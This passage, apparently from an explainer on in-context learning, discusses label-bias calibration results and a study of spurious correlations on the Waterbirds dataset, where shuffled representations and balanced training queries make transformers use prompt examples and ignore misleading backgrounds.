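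The last method's lead in accuracy is doubtful. In a later paper, *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, Lin, Wang and You (2025) list the method's average accuracy as 67.2 percent instead of 72.0, mainly because its result on a drug-interaction dataset is 29.4 percent instead of 69.3. Their new method, which chooses between the two fitted corrections for each class, reaches 72.2 percent with a gap of 15.0 points. They also note that including every class among the worked examples gives only limited help.

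These corrections work as long as the probabilities still distinguish one input from another. When every example in Liu's prompts had the same label, standard calibration left accuracy 40 points short.

### Rare combinations of label and background

Sometimes both labels are equally common, but one of them rarely appears with some other feature. Suppose half the clerk's records are for cracked parts, and nine out of ten cracked parts came from one supplier while nine out of ten sound parts came from another. A model could classify parts by supplier and be right 90 percent of the time. It would fail on the exceptions, and changing its threshold wouldn't help, because the labels are already balanced.

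Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* using Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. They trained a transformer on prompts of up to 512 labelled images, each represented by the output of a pretrained image network. Each prompt contained about 25 water birds on land and 25 land birds on water.

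With ordinary training, the model did not use the examples in its prompt, because the labels never changed and it could memorise them. It did no better on the worst of the four groups with 512 examples than with two. It also did considerably worse on birds with an unusual background than on the others.

The researchers changed the training prompts to deal with both problems. They shuffled the positions of the numbers that represent each image, using a new order for every prompt, to discourage memorising. To discourage reliance on the background, they kept the examples skewed but drew the training queries equally from all four groups, so the background no longer helped predict a query's label. This is a form of re-balancing, applied while the model learns how to use a prompt.

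Shuffling alone was enough on the original photographs, because the image network mostly represented the birds and not their surroundings. Balanced queries made a large difference on a harder version, in which the researchers added a strong background signal to every image. With both changes, the in-context model beat ordinary training and a standard method that focuses on the worst-performing group. It did so at every prompt length on the harder version and at almost every length on the original. The approach also worked on photographs of faces and on a language task.

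Balancing the groups in the prompt helped as well. Without shuffling, 128 balanced examples gave 86.1 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 84.8 percent for 512 skewed ones. With shuffling, 128 balanced examples gave 90.4 percent. But balancing the groups requires knowing which feature is misleading.

What the model learned did not transfer to other misleading features. The researchers took the model trained on the original photographs and tested it on the harder version, where it was right on every bird with the usual background and wrong on every bird with an unusual one. It had apparently learned to ignore one kind of background signal rather than to work out from the prompt which features are misleading.

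Training on many artificial tasks, each with a different misleading feature, produced a more general model, which worked on species absent from its training data and on the original Waterbirds photographs. It still failed completely on the harder version, while the conventional methods gave useful results from about 32 examples. When the researchers varied the strength of the added background signal, the model kept working until the signal reached about 40 percent of the typical size of an image's representation.
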